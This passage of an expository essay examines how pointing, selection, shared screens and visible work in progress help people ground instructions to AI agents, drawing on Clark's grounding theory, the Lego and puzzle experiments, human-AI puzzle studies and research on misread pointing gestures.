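# Pointing, selecting and shared workspaces as ways to tell AI agents what people want

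## What a person has to convey, and the channels available

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person by acting on files, web pages, other software or a robot's body. People mostly tell agents what they want in words. Often the person and the agent also have access to the same screen, document or room, so the person can also communicate by pointing at a thing, selecting it, changing it by hand or leaving it in a particular condition. Shared environment state is everything in such a workspace that both can perceive, from the current selection to the arrangement of the furniture. It can settle questions that words leave open, but it can also mislead, for instance when an agent treats an old selection as a new instruction.

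A user looking at a half-finished web page with several boxes might tell an agent, "make this bigger". The phrase comes from Ginsberg and Lu's *A visual editor for the Cursor Browser*, which announces a tool in the code editor Cursor that lets a user click on part of a running page and describe a change. The user's intent has three parts: the referent (which box "this" stands for), the operation (what should happen to it) and the scope (how far the change should reach). The words alone don't identify the referent, and they specify the operation only roughly, since "bigger" might mean wider, taller or with larger type. They don't specify the scope at all. The user may want to enlarge only this box, every box of the same kind, or this box on large screens but not on phones.

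An agent can understand one part of a request and miss another. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling errors in agents, distinguishes an agent that does not know what the user wants from one that knows the user wants something clicked but cannot tell which button. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for robots. "The cup" is referentially ambiguous in a room with several cups, while "deal with the cup" has an ambiguous action, because the robot might set it upright, move it or discard it. About 80% of the 11,601 ambiguous instructions in the paper's collection are referentially ambiguous. That share is a poor guide to how people talk, because a language model wrote many of the instructions from templates aimed at each type of ambiguity. The paper's classification also has no separate category for scope, which matters more for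 a box on a website than for a cup.

*ElderBench* (2026), a collection of older adults' instructions to phone agents, comes closer to ordinary speech. In 12.85% of the instructions, the user relied on something on the screen, as in "Screenshot this page". Another 19.28% were indirect, such as a complaint that the sound was too low to hear. More than a fifth of those contained no explicit verb, so the agent had to infer the operation. The baseline instructions used for comparison included neither kind, which suggests that a test made up of instructions like those would not show how well agents handle either one.

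Words like "this", "that" and "there" are deictic expressions, which means that what they refer to depends on the situation in which someone says them. In *Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness*, Gutwin and Greenberg quote a conversation between two people solving a puzzle. It is full of lines like "Could be that thing" and is nearly unintelligible to anyone who cannot see the pieces. A movement can also show what a deictic expression refers to. In *Just Like This*, El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto (2026) built a system for 3D scenes in which a user says "put a door on this gate, opening like this" while pointing at the gate and tracing an arc in the air. The speech specifies the kind of object, the pointing shows where it goes, and the arc gives evidence about where the hinge is and how far and how fast the door swings.

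### Common ground and grounding

For "this" to work, speaker and listener must have the same box in mind, and each must be able to count on the other having it in mind. They rely on what the psychologist Herbert Clark calls common ground. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines it as everything that a group of people know, believe, perceive or assume and take themselves to share. It includes their immediate surroundings, among which Clark (1996), in *Using language*, counts gestures, facial expressions and nearby events.

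Two people can have the same information without it being common ground between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends the same message separately to Barney. Both men know about her visit, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had addressed one message to both of them, the visit would be common ground. A user and an agent can easily end up in a similar position when an editor automatically gives the agent a list of open files (such automatically supplied state is called ambient context). A user who doesn't know that the agent has the list has no reason to word a request with it in mind, or to correct the impression it gives.

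Grounding is how two parties check that one has understood the other. According to Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991), people try to reach the point where both believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for current purposes. Every contribution to a conversation has two phases in their account. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On this account, Alan did not succeed in asking his question just by uttering it, because Barbara still had to show that she had understood.

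People need more evidence that a listener has understood when more is at stake. A murmur from the listener is enough for gossip, but callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator over 70% of the time. By the same reasoning, an agent needs less confirmation before resizing a box, which the user can undo in a second, than before deleting a folder.

With language models, this checking tends to fall more on the person. Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners and concluded that in much back-and-forth work with a model, the human has to find out what went wrong and steer the model back. Some teams ask the model to restate its assumptions so they can catch a misreading before it does damage. These findings rest on practitioners' accounts, and the researchers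 did not measure how much of the repair each side did.

### Where understanding can fail

*Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) sorts misunderstandings into four levels of joint action. Its example is another recorded question, in which Alan asks Beth whether she was there when "they erected the new signs". Beth has to attend to his voice, identify his words, understand what he means by them, and consider answering. If she had missed the utterance, she might have said "What?" If she had missed one word, she might have asked "Did what to the new signs?" She heard every word but did not understand which signs he meant, so she asked "which new signs?" A person who understands the question may still reply that she does not recall.

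The request to enlarge a box can fail at the same four points:

1. At the level of attending, the agent never receives the request. In the system that El Alaoui and colleagues built, the microphone does not listen while the system itself is talking, so a user who talks over it has to start again.
2. At the level of identifying the words, the speech recogniser turns "bigger" into "figure".
3. At the level of understanding, the agent has the right words and enlarges the wrong box.
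4. At the level of taking up the proposal, the agent has worked out the box and the change but does not make it, perhaps because it lacks permission to edit the file.

Pointing and selecting help mainly at the third level. They don't help when a permission is missing, and they add attention problems of their own, since a camera can lose track of a hand just as a microphone can miss a word.

Success at a higher level is evidence of success below it, which Clark and Krych call downward evidence. Beth's eventual "no" shows that she understood the question, and therefore that she heard the words. With an agent, the user can make this inference only if they can inspect what it did, because a message reading "Done" could follow a correct edit or an edit to the wrong box. El Alaoui and colleagues give the user better evidence by showing a ribbon that traces the captured hand movement, then a moving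 preview of the door opening as the system has interpreted it. If the ribbon is right but the preview is wrong, the user can tell that the system tracked the movement correctly but misinterpreted it.

### Channels in the environment

People communicate both deliberately and unintentionally in a shared workspace. Clark and Krych call an act a signal when both people understand that one of them means something by it for the other. A signal can be wordless, like a nod or, in Clark's example, the rope ladder that Juliet hangs from her window to tell Romeo he can safely visit. A symptom is an act that nobody intends as a message, such as muttering to oneself, though an observer may still infer from it what the person is thinking. Software has difficulty telling signals from symptoms because clicking a box to ask about it and clicking it absent-mindedly while reading can produce identical data.

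Pointing is normally a signal, while gaze is more often a symptom, although people can also look at something deliberately to indicate it. *DeicticVLA* (2026), a study of how people instruct robots, groups pointing and gaze with sketches, clicks and hand-drawn boxes because they all indicate a region in the robot's current view. It excludes pictures of the finished result because they describe a goal without indicating anything in front of the robot.

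Even a clear gesture may need interpretation. Clark (2005), in *Coordinating with each other in a material world*, discusses couples who used a blueprint to plan how to furnish a house. One woman rubbed her finger over a patch of the paper and said "We need a plant here". She touched the paper but meant a spot in the imagined house, and her partner had to make the connection. Similarly, an agent has to connect the place where someone clicks on a web page to an element of the page, and that element to the code that draws it. If someone asks for a bigger box and the same code draws twelve boxes, changing it may enlarge all twelve, so the agent still needs to know whether the person meant one box or all of them.

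Selecting something is like pointing at it, except that the selection persists. Nilsson, Huang and Lu explain in *Direct agents with visual prompts in Design Mode* that picking an element in Cursor's Design Mode sends the agent the element's identity in the code and a screenshot of its surroundings, which is more exact than pointing with a finger. Clark observes that people who hold a pointing gesture end it once they believe the other person has taken it in, so ending it also carries meaning. A highlighted paragraph, however, may stay highlighted long after the user has moved on to something else.

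Edits to a shared object come closer to showing the operation the user wants. Dragging the corner of a box specifies an exact size, which the word "bigger" does not. Gutwin and Greenberg call it feedthrough when a change to an object informs onlookers as well as the person making it. In the Calgary air traffic control centre, for example, the departures controller sees an aircraft's status change from "approaching" to "landed" and infers what the arrivals controller has been doing. An edit does not show whether the user wants the same change made elsewhere, or wants anything more done at all. Cursor's visual editor addresses the second question by having the user rearrange the page and then tell the agent to apply the new layout.

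The remaining channel is the state left behind by earlier activity, such as open files, old versions and the order of things on a desk. Most of this isn't meant to communicate anything, but people can also arrange things deliberately to show what they want. A shopper asks the clerk to ring up a bottle of shampoo by moving it from the shelf to the checkout counter. Users can also refer to earlier states in words. *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026) describes a system that accepts instructions such as "restore it to its original size", where the difficulty is deciding which of several earlier states the user means.

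These channels can run in either direction. The agent may receive the user's state, such as the selection or the direction of gaze, or the user may watch the agent's work in progress and object early. One can happen without the other. For example, an agent can receive a constant stream of screenshots from a user who sees none of its work until the end. People watch a great deal when they can. In a study that Gutwin and Greenberg cite, pilots spent over 60% of their time looking across at their partner's display while the partner was operating it. Clark and Krych's experiment, in which one person tells another how to assemble Lego models, varies whether the instructor can see the work.

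El Alaoui and colleagues' system communicates in both directions, using a hand tracker for input from the user and a preview for output to the user. The 12 participants declared 89% of trials complete when they could use speech, pointing and demonstration together, compared with 47% with speech alone. The comparison varied the input methods, so it does not measure how much the previews contributed. The adjusted tests did not establish a difference in accuracy, time or number of words.

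### Typed text and a shared screen

Clark and Brennan's explanation of why grounding is easier in some media than in others starts from eight properties that a medium may have. Face-to-face talk has six of them, all but reviewability and revisability, which are the only two that letters and email have. The table extends the theory, which Clark and Brennan wrote about pairs of people, by applying five of the properties to a person instructing an agent.

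| Property | What it means | Typed text | Shared screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both parties have the same surroundings | Absent; the user must describe the page | Partial; both have the page, but not the room around it |
| Visibility | The parties can see each other | Absent | Usually absent, though a cursor can stand in for a hand |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Low; turns mostly alternate | Higher, if the user can watch and keep selecting while the agent works |
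| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over earlier messages | High; the conversation stays on the screen | Low, unless the software keeps a history of gestures and edits |
| Revisability | The sender can change a message before the other gets it | High, until the user presses Enter | Low if the agent receives every action live, higher if the user submits a batch |

People can still understand each other when a channel lacks a property, but some ways of reaching understanding take more effort. Clark and Brennan expect people to choose whichever way takes the least combined effort. Pointing takes almost none when both parties can see the object. In typed text, the user has to write something like "the second grey box under the heading", and the agent has to work out which box that means. But text lets the user pause before pressing Enter, for longer than would be comfortable in conversation.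 The user can use that time to state the scope of the request, for which there may be no convenient gesture.

Most products let people combine the two, and the design determines which properties remain. When a user draws on a page in Design Mode, the drawing sits over a frozen frame, so the agent gets the page as it was when the user reacted to it. This gives up some immediacy in exchange for a fixed record. Design Mode also lets the user send a second edit before the agent has finished the first. This reduces waiting but weakens sequentiality, another of Clark and Brennan's properties, which keeps turns in order. A user who says "now make it match" may be looking at a page that the first edit has not yet changed.

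### Counting the possible intents

Counting possible intents shows how much each channel can contribute. Suppose the page has 8 boxes, the agent can perform 4 operations on any of them, and a change can have any of 3 scopes: this box, all boxes of its kind on the page, or all boxes of its kind on the site. Before the user conveys anything, there are 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 possible intents. Selecting a box fixes the referent and leaves 4 × 3 = 12. Naming only the operation leaves 8 × 3 = 24. Doing both leaves 3, one for each scope, and the user needs a few more words, such as "just this one", to specify the scope.

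In this example, the selection rules out more possibilities than the verb does, but only because there are more boxes than operations. With 3 boxes and 10 operations, the verb would rule out more. The count also treats all combinations as equally likely, which they seldom are. Models that infer goals by Bayes' rule use probabilities instead.

The more serious assumptions are that the software reads the selection correctly and that the user meant it as part of the request. Suppose the user wants the fifth box enlarged, but the second is still selected from earlier. Naming the operation alone would have left 24 possibilities, including the right one, but adding the old selection leaves only 3 wrong ones.

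Selections that are sometimes stale can still be worth using. If an agent knows the operation but guesses the box and scope at random, it is right once in 24 times. If it trusts the selection and guesses only the scope, it is right with probability *p*/3, where *p* is the probability that the selection matches the box the user means. That is better whenever *p* is above 1/8, the chance of picking the right box at random. But an agent can also ask the user which box they mean, and it has an obvious reason to do so when 24 candidates are left. Trusting the selection leaves 3 candidates that all concern the same box, so the agent no longer has that reason to ask and may enlarge the wrong box.

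## Building blocks and solving puzzles with a partner whose work is visible

Psychologists have measured how much it helps people to see a human partner's work in progress. In their experiments, a director knows what the finished object should look like, and a builder assembles it from parts. The director's role is like a user's, and the builder's is like an agent's. The experimenters vary how much of the builder's work the director can see.

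### The Lego experiment

Clark and Krych paired up 76 Stanford students who did not know each other and had every pair build the same ten Lego models. One student in each pair, the director, had a finished prototype behind a small screen. The other, the builder, sat at the far end of a two-metre table with dozens of loose blocks. Each model had six to eight large blocks and resembled nothing in particular, so the director could not simply ask for a bridge or an animal.

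Twenty-eight pairs could talk as much as they liked while they worked. In 14 of them, a low barrier across the table hid the builder's blocks and hands from the director, while the other 14 directors had a clear view. For half of the models, a second, higher barrier also hid the partners' faces from each other. The remaining ten pairs did not interact. Their directors recorded instructions on tape, and each builder later worked from one director's tape, pausing and rewinding as often as they wanted.

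The table gives the results for the pairs who could talk. The figures for words and deictic expressions come from 16 of these pairs, and the checking times come from one model that the researchers timed on video.

| | Director could see the builder's work | Director could not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per model | 90 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Words per model | 213 | 450 |
| Share of time spent checking | 5% | 21% |
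| Turns with a deictic expression | 31% | 11% |
| Models with an error | 5 of 140 | 7 of 140 |

Seeing the work helped partners, but seeing each other's faces cut their average time by only eight seconds, which could easily be chance.

Clark and Krych measured checking as the time between a block reaching its correct position and the director starting to describe the next one. Ben, whose director could not see his blocks, kept describing what was in front of him and waiting for a "yeah" before they moved on. Betty, whose director could see her blocks, placed the same block without speaking, and her director looked at it and went straight on to the next instruction. Builders in full view completed five models with one word each, while builders behind the barrier always used at least 12.

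Handling a block took about two and a half times as long without the view, and checking took about eleven times as long. But checking accounts for only about a third of the extra time. The rest was spent before the block was in place, while the director described it and the builder worked out what the description meant.

Accuracy hardly changed. Each of the 12 faulty models had a single block out of place. With so few errors, the experiment had almost no room to show an improvement, a problem known as a floor effect. It is therefore unclear whether seeing the work prevents mistakes on tasks that people often get wrong. The experiment does show that people who lose the view can make up for it by talking, but they need roughly twice as much time and twice as many words.

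Being able to talk mattered far more for accuracy. Builders who worked from a tape got 39% of the models wrong, compared with 5% for pairs who could talk but whose directors could not see the work. They got 12.5% of the individual blocks wrong, compared with 0.8%. The best taped pair did only as well as the worst talking pair. One builder got all ten models wrong, and when Clark and Krych gave the same tape to a second builder, he got nine wrong, so the instructions were mostly at fault.

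The comparison is imperfect because the experimenter showed the talking pairs any mistakes after each model, while directors who tape-recorded their instructions never found out how well those instructions had worked. But the talking pairs made so few mistakes that they cannot have learned much from them, so this feedback is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

Interaction prevented the errors, and seeing the partner's work made interaction easier. A user who writes one long prompt and comes back when the agent has finished works much like the taped directors, although typed instructions are easier to revise. Clark and Krych point out that novelists and reporters get their meaning across without immediate feedback. They attribute this to training and experience in writing and revising, which people speaking without preparation cannot rely on.

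### Showing instead of asking

To find out why the view helped so much, Clark and Krych went through 16 video clips of eight pairs and noted the 332 moments when the builder's hands came to rest. In about 40% of them, the builder was poising a block, or holding it just above where it might go. In another 21%, the builder was holding up a block for the director to inspect. Builders pointed only five times in all the clips.

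Poising a block is a way of asking "does it go here?", and directors treated it that way. They usually answered within a second, and a longer silence tended to mean no. Susan was still telling Tess where a block should go when Tess began trying positions. Susan rejected three and accepted the fourth in about four seconds.

On average, builders began to hold a block ready more than half a second before the director had finished describing where it went. Directors broke off mid-sentence at least 44 times to deal with something the builder had just done, and in most cases they never finished the sentence. A director who can see the block hovering over the right spot doesn't need to finish describing it, which probably explains much of the time saved in getting blocks into place.

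Builders could also ask for help by pausing. In 29 cases they held a block well away from the model or put a hand on one without picking it up, and the director responded with more detail every time.

The builder usually already held the block, so pointing would have added little. Holding a block where it might go shows both the piece and the proposed position in one movement. It also avoids the trouble people have judging where a finger is aimed.

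All of this depended on the builder knowing that the director could see. When a barrier blocked the director's view, builders never held up a block to show it or said "like this?" as they moved one. When the director could see, builders' actions could outweigh their words. Helen told Molly to take the green piece. Molly said "m-hm" but did not reach for it, although it was right in front of her, and Helen repeated the instruction in more detail. A user may well repeat an instruction too if the agent replies "Got it" but nothing on the page moves, and the agent then has two instructions to reconcile.

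An agent could do something close to poising by outlining the box it is about to change and waiting a moment before changing it. The moving preview of the door in El Alaoui and colleagues' system serves this purpose.

In the Lego experiment, the director could see the builder's work, as a designer can when watching an agent rearrange a canvas, but the builder could not see the prototype. The results are therefore a good reason to show users what an agent is doing. They do not show whether receiving the user's selection or a list of open files helps an agent do better.

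### Late views and pieces that are hard to name

Users seldom see an agent's work as well as they would see a partner's across a table. The view may arrive late, cover only part of the page or show the page at a different size. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004) tested defects like these in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* by moving the task onto two computer screens, which let them change the director's view without changing the builder's. The director (the "Helper" in the paper) and the builder (the "Worker") talked aloud while the builder chose four of eight coloured pieces and arranged them to match a target that only the director could see. Next to the target, the director saw a live copy of the builder's work, a copy delayed by three seconds, or no copy.

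Twelve pairs of students each solved 24 puzzles. They took 52.3 seconds per puzzle with the live view, 69.6 with a three-second delay and 76.7 with no view. The difference between the delayed view and no view could be due to chance, so the delay removed most of the benefit and possibly all of it. As with the Lego models, the pairs solved nearly every puzzle correctly, and the researchers compared times instead of errors.

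Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013), in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, mention another of their experiments, which varied the visual delay from 60 milliseconds to 3.3 seconds. Communication broke down once the delay passed about 950 milliseconds. A three-second delay is long for a video call, but not for an agent that sends a screenshot after each step.

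That threshold is close to the time Lego directors took to respond when a builder held a block ready to place. Builders used the timing of a response to tell what it referred to. For example, Ted was already moving his block from one position to another when his director said "yeah". He went back and correctly attached it at the first position, because the director had spoken a tenth of a second before the block reached the other one. If a user sees an agent's work with a delay of a second or more, the user may say "yes, that one" to something the agent has already abandoned.

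How much the view helps also depends on how easily the partners can describe things. In the 2004 experiment, half of the pairs worked with pieces whose colours drifted, changing noticeably about every five seconds. Descriptions like "the red one" soon became outdated, and these pairs gained much more from the live view than the pairs with stable colours did. Overlapping the pieces made the layout harder to describe and slowed everyone down, but it did not reliably make the view more valuable.

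In the first of three experiments published in 2013, Gergle and colleagues replaced drifting colours with tartan patterns, again testing 12 pairs. Tartans took much longer than plain colours without a view, but a live view almost eliminated the difference. The design and overall times (51, 69 and 75 seconds) are so close to those of 2004 that counting the two experiments as independent confirmations would be rash.

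A button labelled "Save" on a web page is like a plain red puzzle piece, because its name is enough to find it. The fourth of seven grey boxes is more like a tartan piece, which is harder to identify in words. By this reasoning, seeing which element the agent has picked helps a user more when they ask for a change to the grey box than when they ask for a change to the button.

In the 2004 experiment, builders also spoke differently when the director could not see their work, even though their own screen looked the same in every condition. They did more of the talking, telling the director what they had understood and where they had put things. After adjustment for time and amount of speech, acknowledgements of understanding were more than twice as common as with the live view. The builders were taking into account what their partner could not see, which is one of the main ways human pairs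 stay accurate without a live view.

### Separating grounding from awareness of the task

Seeing the work supports grounding, because the director can tell whether the builder has understood the last instruction. It also keeps the director aware of the state of the task, including how far the work has got and what should come next. Gergle and colleagues illustrate this second benefit with a nurse in an operating theatre who sees the surgeon nick an artery and can get the sutures ready before anyone asks for them.

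Ordinarily a single glance does both. Gergle and colleagues therefore looked for views that would spoil one and spare the other.

Their second experiment, with 32 pairs, was meant to disrupt grounding. On some puzzles they flipped the director's copy of the work area and rotated it by 45, 90 or 135 degrees. They did the same to the target, so the director could still check whether a piece was in the right place by comparing the two. But "to the left" no longer meant the same thing on both screens. Pairs took 85.9 seconds per puzzle with mismatched views and 37.1 with matching ones.

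The transcripts fit this account. With mismatched views, the partners used fewer phrases such as "on the left side" and "on top of". They did not make more remarks about progress, such as "ready for the next one?", as would be expected if directors were losing track of the task. One director gave up describing positions and steered a piece by saying "keep going" seven times while watching it move.

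That method needs a live picture. On half of the puzzles, the director saw only snapshots, which the builder sent by pressing a button. When the views did not match, pairs took considerably longer with snapshots than with a live picture, even though builders tried to compensate by sending nearly 12 snapshots on average, up from about 5.

Because the researchers also turned the target, the director's words became misleading as well as harder to confirm. An instruction to put a piece on the left could send it to the wrong place on the builder's screen. The 49 seconds therefore measure the extra time two people need when they describe the same thing from different angles. No pair in this experiment worked without any view, so it does not show whether a mismatched view is worse than none.

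Users and agents can have mismatched views even when no one has rotated anything. If the user's window is wide and the agent's browser is narrow, a box that the user sees on the right may appear below the others on the agent's screen.

In the third experiment, with 24 pairs, the researchers tried to reduce awareness by shrinking the director's view. Pairs took an average of 54.5 seconds when the director saw the whole work area, 59.1 with a window the size of four pieces, 67.6 with a window the size of one piece, and 92.4 with no view. A one-piece window shows whether the builder has picked up the right piece, but not how the whole puzzle is coming along. The researchers therefore attribute the time saved by adding a one-piece window mainly to grounding, and the further savings from larger views mainly to awareness. On that reading, about two thirds of the total time saved came from seeing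 the one piece in play.

Here the transcripts changed in the opposite way from those in the second experiment. As the window shrank, the partners made more remarks like "ok, done" but used spatial phrases about as often as before. One director, looking through a small window that the builder controlled, asked the builder to pan across the whole puzzle to check it.

The separation between awareness and grounding is not complete, though. Going from the one-piece window to the four-piece window helped more with tartans than with plain colours, which should not have happened if the larger window improved only awareness. Gergle and colleagues suggest that the small window also made it harder to agree on positions, which is part of grounding. The small window must also have given directors some idea of progress. There is decent evidence that a shared view helps with both awareness and grounding,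 but the two-thirds figure is rough.

The experiment also compared ways of controlling the window. With tartans, pairs did better when the window followed the builder's cursor automatically than when either partner had to move it by hand. The director could then see which piece the builder was holding without anyone having to show it. For someone supervising an agent on a long page, a comparable view would scroll to wherever the agent is working.

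### The same puzzle by typed chat

All of these pairs spoke to each other, whereas people often type to agents. In *Persistence Matters*, Gergle, Millen and colleagues had 16 pairs solve the puzzle by text chat, half with a live view and half without. The pairs with the view took 92.3 seconds per puzzle, and those without it took 197.0. The view cut the time by more than half, compared with about a third in the spoken experiments.

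The two kinds of experiment used different people, so the comparison is only approximate, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A speaker can say "mm-hm" or break off mid-sentence with almost no effort. In chat, every such check takes a typed message, so a view of the partner's work that makes the check unnecessary saves more effort.

The researchers also varied how much of the earlier conversation stayed on the screen. Pairs who could see about six turns took 136.5 seconds on average, against 152.8 for those who could see only about one. Rereading the conversation helped, but much less than seeing the work. A likely reason is that partners rereading old messages find only what they already told each other, while a director who sees the work gets new information.

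Human pairs who could neither speak nor share a view worked slowly but still solved almost all the puzzles correctly.

### The same puzzle with an AI partner

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, February 2026) adapted the puzzle to find out whether people and language models work together in the same way. The researchers recruited 40 people online and paired each with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was several generations old by the end of that year. Half of the participants directed while GPT-4.1 built, and the other half built while GPT-4.1 directed. Within each group, half of the directors received a snapshot of the work whenever the builder sent a message, and the rest received only the text.

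The target again had four pieces, but the builder had to find them among 24, many of them alike. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four more that used the same target pieces in new arrangements, so partners could agree on names for them. The researchers recorded whether the result matched the target exactly, how many words and messages the pair used, and what each partner called the pieces. They also had a newer model, GPT-5.2, label each message as presenting something, asking for clarification, repairing a misunderstanding or accepting what the other had said.

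Pairs made up of a person and GPT-4.1 matched the target more often with a shared view, and the difference was well beyond chance. The amount they wrote did not differ significantly. By contrast, human pairs in the earlier experiments talked more and took longer without the shared view, but still got the model or puzzle right.

A study of 40 pairs could miss a moderate difference in word counts. The labelled messages make the finding more convincing, because clarification requests and repairs were significantly rarer without the view, when the partners needed them most. GPT-4.1 tended to accept what people told it without checking. When it was the director and a person asked whether a piece was in the right place, it replied that it could not see their progress and went on to the next piece. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking because asking did not help.

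Corrections did not always last either. One person, who could see the board, told GPT-4.1 to rotate a cream-coloured piece by 90 degrees and had to give the same correction when the piece reappeared in the next puzzle.

The pairs did show other parts of the human pattern. With a shared view, human directors used fewer words from one puzzle to the next, and builders asked for clarification less often over time. Directors relied on what they saw to catch mistakes. But pairs did not become more accurate with practice, and they developed few shared names. GPT-4.1 kept repeating full descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" once a shorter phrase would have been enough.

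People did most of the adapting. GPT-4.1 needed code numbers to move the pieces, and it mentioned them in its messages. Some people without a view then began to use the numbers too, as in "put ID0 on 0,0". This made their instructions precise, but they had to remember which number belonged to which piece or ask for a list.

The comparison with human pairs is limited because no two people solved this version of the puzzle together. The 24 similar pieces, as well as the model, may have contributed to the errors. Typing alone probably doesn't explain them, because human pairs did well by chat, though they had only eight pieces to choose from. In half of the pairs with a view, a person watched the model's work, and in the other half the model received pictures of the person's work. The accuracy result combines the two, so it doesn't show which helped more.

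*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, looks more closely at the case that resembles ordinary use of an agent, in which a person gives instructions and the model acts out of sight. The models tested were GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, the lowest share, and GPT-5 on 16.7%, the highest. GPT-5's rate is an improvement, but still low for a task in which the error rate rose from zero with the most detailed instructions to 77% with vague ones.

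When the researchers asked the models how likely each candidate piece was to be the right one, the models reported more uncertainty for vaguer instructions. But adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% and barely changed the reported uncertainty. Like the agent that trusts an old selection, a model in this position has little reason to ask which piece the person means.

The researchers then asked 210 people to judge recorded moves from the director's side. When people could not see the board and had only the model's original message, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell them from the right ones. The messages often didn't help because the model tended to repeat the director's own description. For example, if two pieces are pink with a spiral, a reply that the pink spiral is in place is true whichever piece the model chose.

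Better messages made a large difference. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece, and expressed doubt about wrong moves, people accepted only 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones. They detected errors about as well as people who could see the board. The participants were judging recordings, so the study measures how well people notice mistakes but doesn't show whether they could correct them with the model.

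The researchers had to know in advance which moves were wrong to place those expressions of doubt. When they placed them according to the model's own uncertainty instead, people deferred to the doubts but did not make better decisions. With a visible board, the director can compare the piece with the target directly, so catching a mistake does not depend on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

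## Pointing at things: how people and AI models misread it

A user who struggles to describe the fourth of seven grey boxes can point at it instead. The observer may still pick out the wrong object, or find the right one but misunderstand what the user means by pointing at it. Psychologists have measured how far observers miss the object, while philosophers have mostly discussed the second problem, which can remain even when the finger touches the object.

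### What the finger leaves open

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), from section 28 onwards, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who tries to define the number two by pointing at two nuts. The learner might take "two" to be a name for this group of nuts. The teacher could say "this number" instead, but that helps only a learner who already knows what a number is. A few sections later, Wittgenstein asks the reader to point at a piece of paper, then at its shape, then at its colour, though the finger does the same thing each time.

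In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine describes a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might also apply to the attached parts of a rabbit, or to a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The linguist cannot tell which is meant by pointing, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage.

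Quine's alternatives hardly matter to someone who wants a bigger box, since enlarging the box is the same as enlarging all its attached parts. Wittgenstein's do matter, because a user who points at one box and says "make the others like this" may mean its colour or its size. An agent that has correctly identified the box still has to choose between them.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues in *Origins of Human Communication* (2008) that people usually know what a gesture means from what they are doing together and what they both know. Suppose two friends are walking to a library and one points at some bicycles by the wall. Without more context, the other doesn't know why. If both know that one of the bicycles belongs to the second friend's former boyfriend, she will take the gesture as a warning that he is inside. If both know that someone recently stole her bicycle, she will take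 it to mean that the bicycle has turned up.

Infants already use shared activity to interpret pointing. In *Infants Use Shared Experience to Interpret Pointing Gestures* (2009), Liebal, Tomasello and colleagues had two adults each do a different activity with an infant, and then one of them pointed at an object. The 18-month-olds responded according to what they had done with that adult, while the 14-month-olds managed only a simpler version of the task.

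Tomasello's explanation of how people cope with an ambiguous gesture is compatible with Wittgenstein's view that the gesture is ambiguous by itself. It also suggests that an agent will have trouble at the start of a new session, when it has no earlier conversation to help it interpret the gesture. If the user has just been discussing colours with the agent, "like this" probably concerns colour.

### Why observers look too high

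When the target is out of reach, the observer also has to work out where the finger is aimed. Herbort and Kunde (2015), in *Spatial (Mis-)Interpretation of Pointing Gestures to Distal Referents*, found that people use one rule to point and another to interpret pointing. When 64 students pointed at marks on a pole one to three metres away, they stretched out an arm and put the fingertip on the line from their eye to the mark. When the same students judged where a computer-drawn man was pointing, they extended the line of his arm.

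A line from the eye through the fingertip explained 98% of the variance in the pointing task, while a line along the arm explained 55%. For the judgments, a model that extended the arm explained 91%, and one that started from the eye explained 40%.

Since the eye is higher than the shoulder, an observer who follows the arm ends up above the target. Suppose the eye is directly above the shoulder at a height *h*, the fingertip is a horizontal distance *a* in front of them, and the target is at a distance *D*. If the pointer lines up eye, fingertip and target, the extended arm passes above the target by

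*h* × (*D* − *a*) / *a*.

The error does not depend on the target's height. With an eye 20 cm above the shoulder and a fingertip 70 cm in front, the error is about 9 cm at one metre, 37 cm at two metres and 66 cm at three. It is zero when the finger touches the target.

Observers do not extend the arm in a perfectly straight line, however. As the distance grows, their guesses drift towards the height of the pointer's shoulder. Herbort and Kunde model this with Bayes' rule, as a weighted average of the extended line and a prior expectation that targets tend to be at about shoulder height. The weight on the prior is

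*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *d*²),

where *d* is the distance in metres and *w*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the observer relies on the prior. As *d* grows, the extended line becomes less reliable and the prior counts for more. On average its weight was about 6% at one metre and 35% at three. For a target at shoulder height in the example above, a weight of 35% reduces the error at three metres from 66 cm to about 43 cm.

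The observers almost completely ignored where the drawn man was looking. A 10-degree tilt of his arm moved their guesses by 35 cm at three metres, while the same tilt of his head moved them by 0.6 cm. Yet they could judge his gaze from his head well when his arms hung at his sides and the experimenters asked where he was looking. Making 150 pointing gestures themselves just beforehand did not change how students judged the drawn man's gestures.

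### Instructions and viewpoint

Herbort and Kunde (2016), in *How to point and to interpret pointing gestures?*, then tried to reduce the error in live pairs. The pointer indicated numbered squares, each 4 cm high, on a pole, and an observer standing two metres to the pointer's right wrote down the number. In 11 of the 12 pairs who received no advice, the observer did not mention using the line from the eye when asked afterwards. These 11 observers guessed 20.6 cm too high on average, or about five squares.

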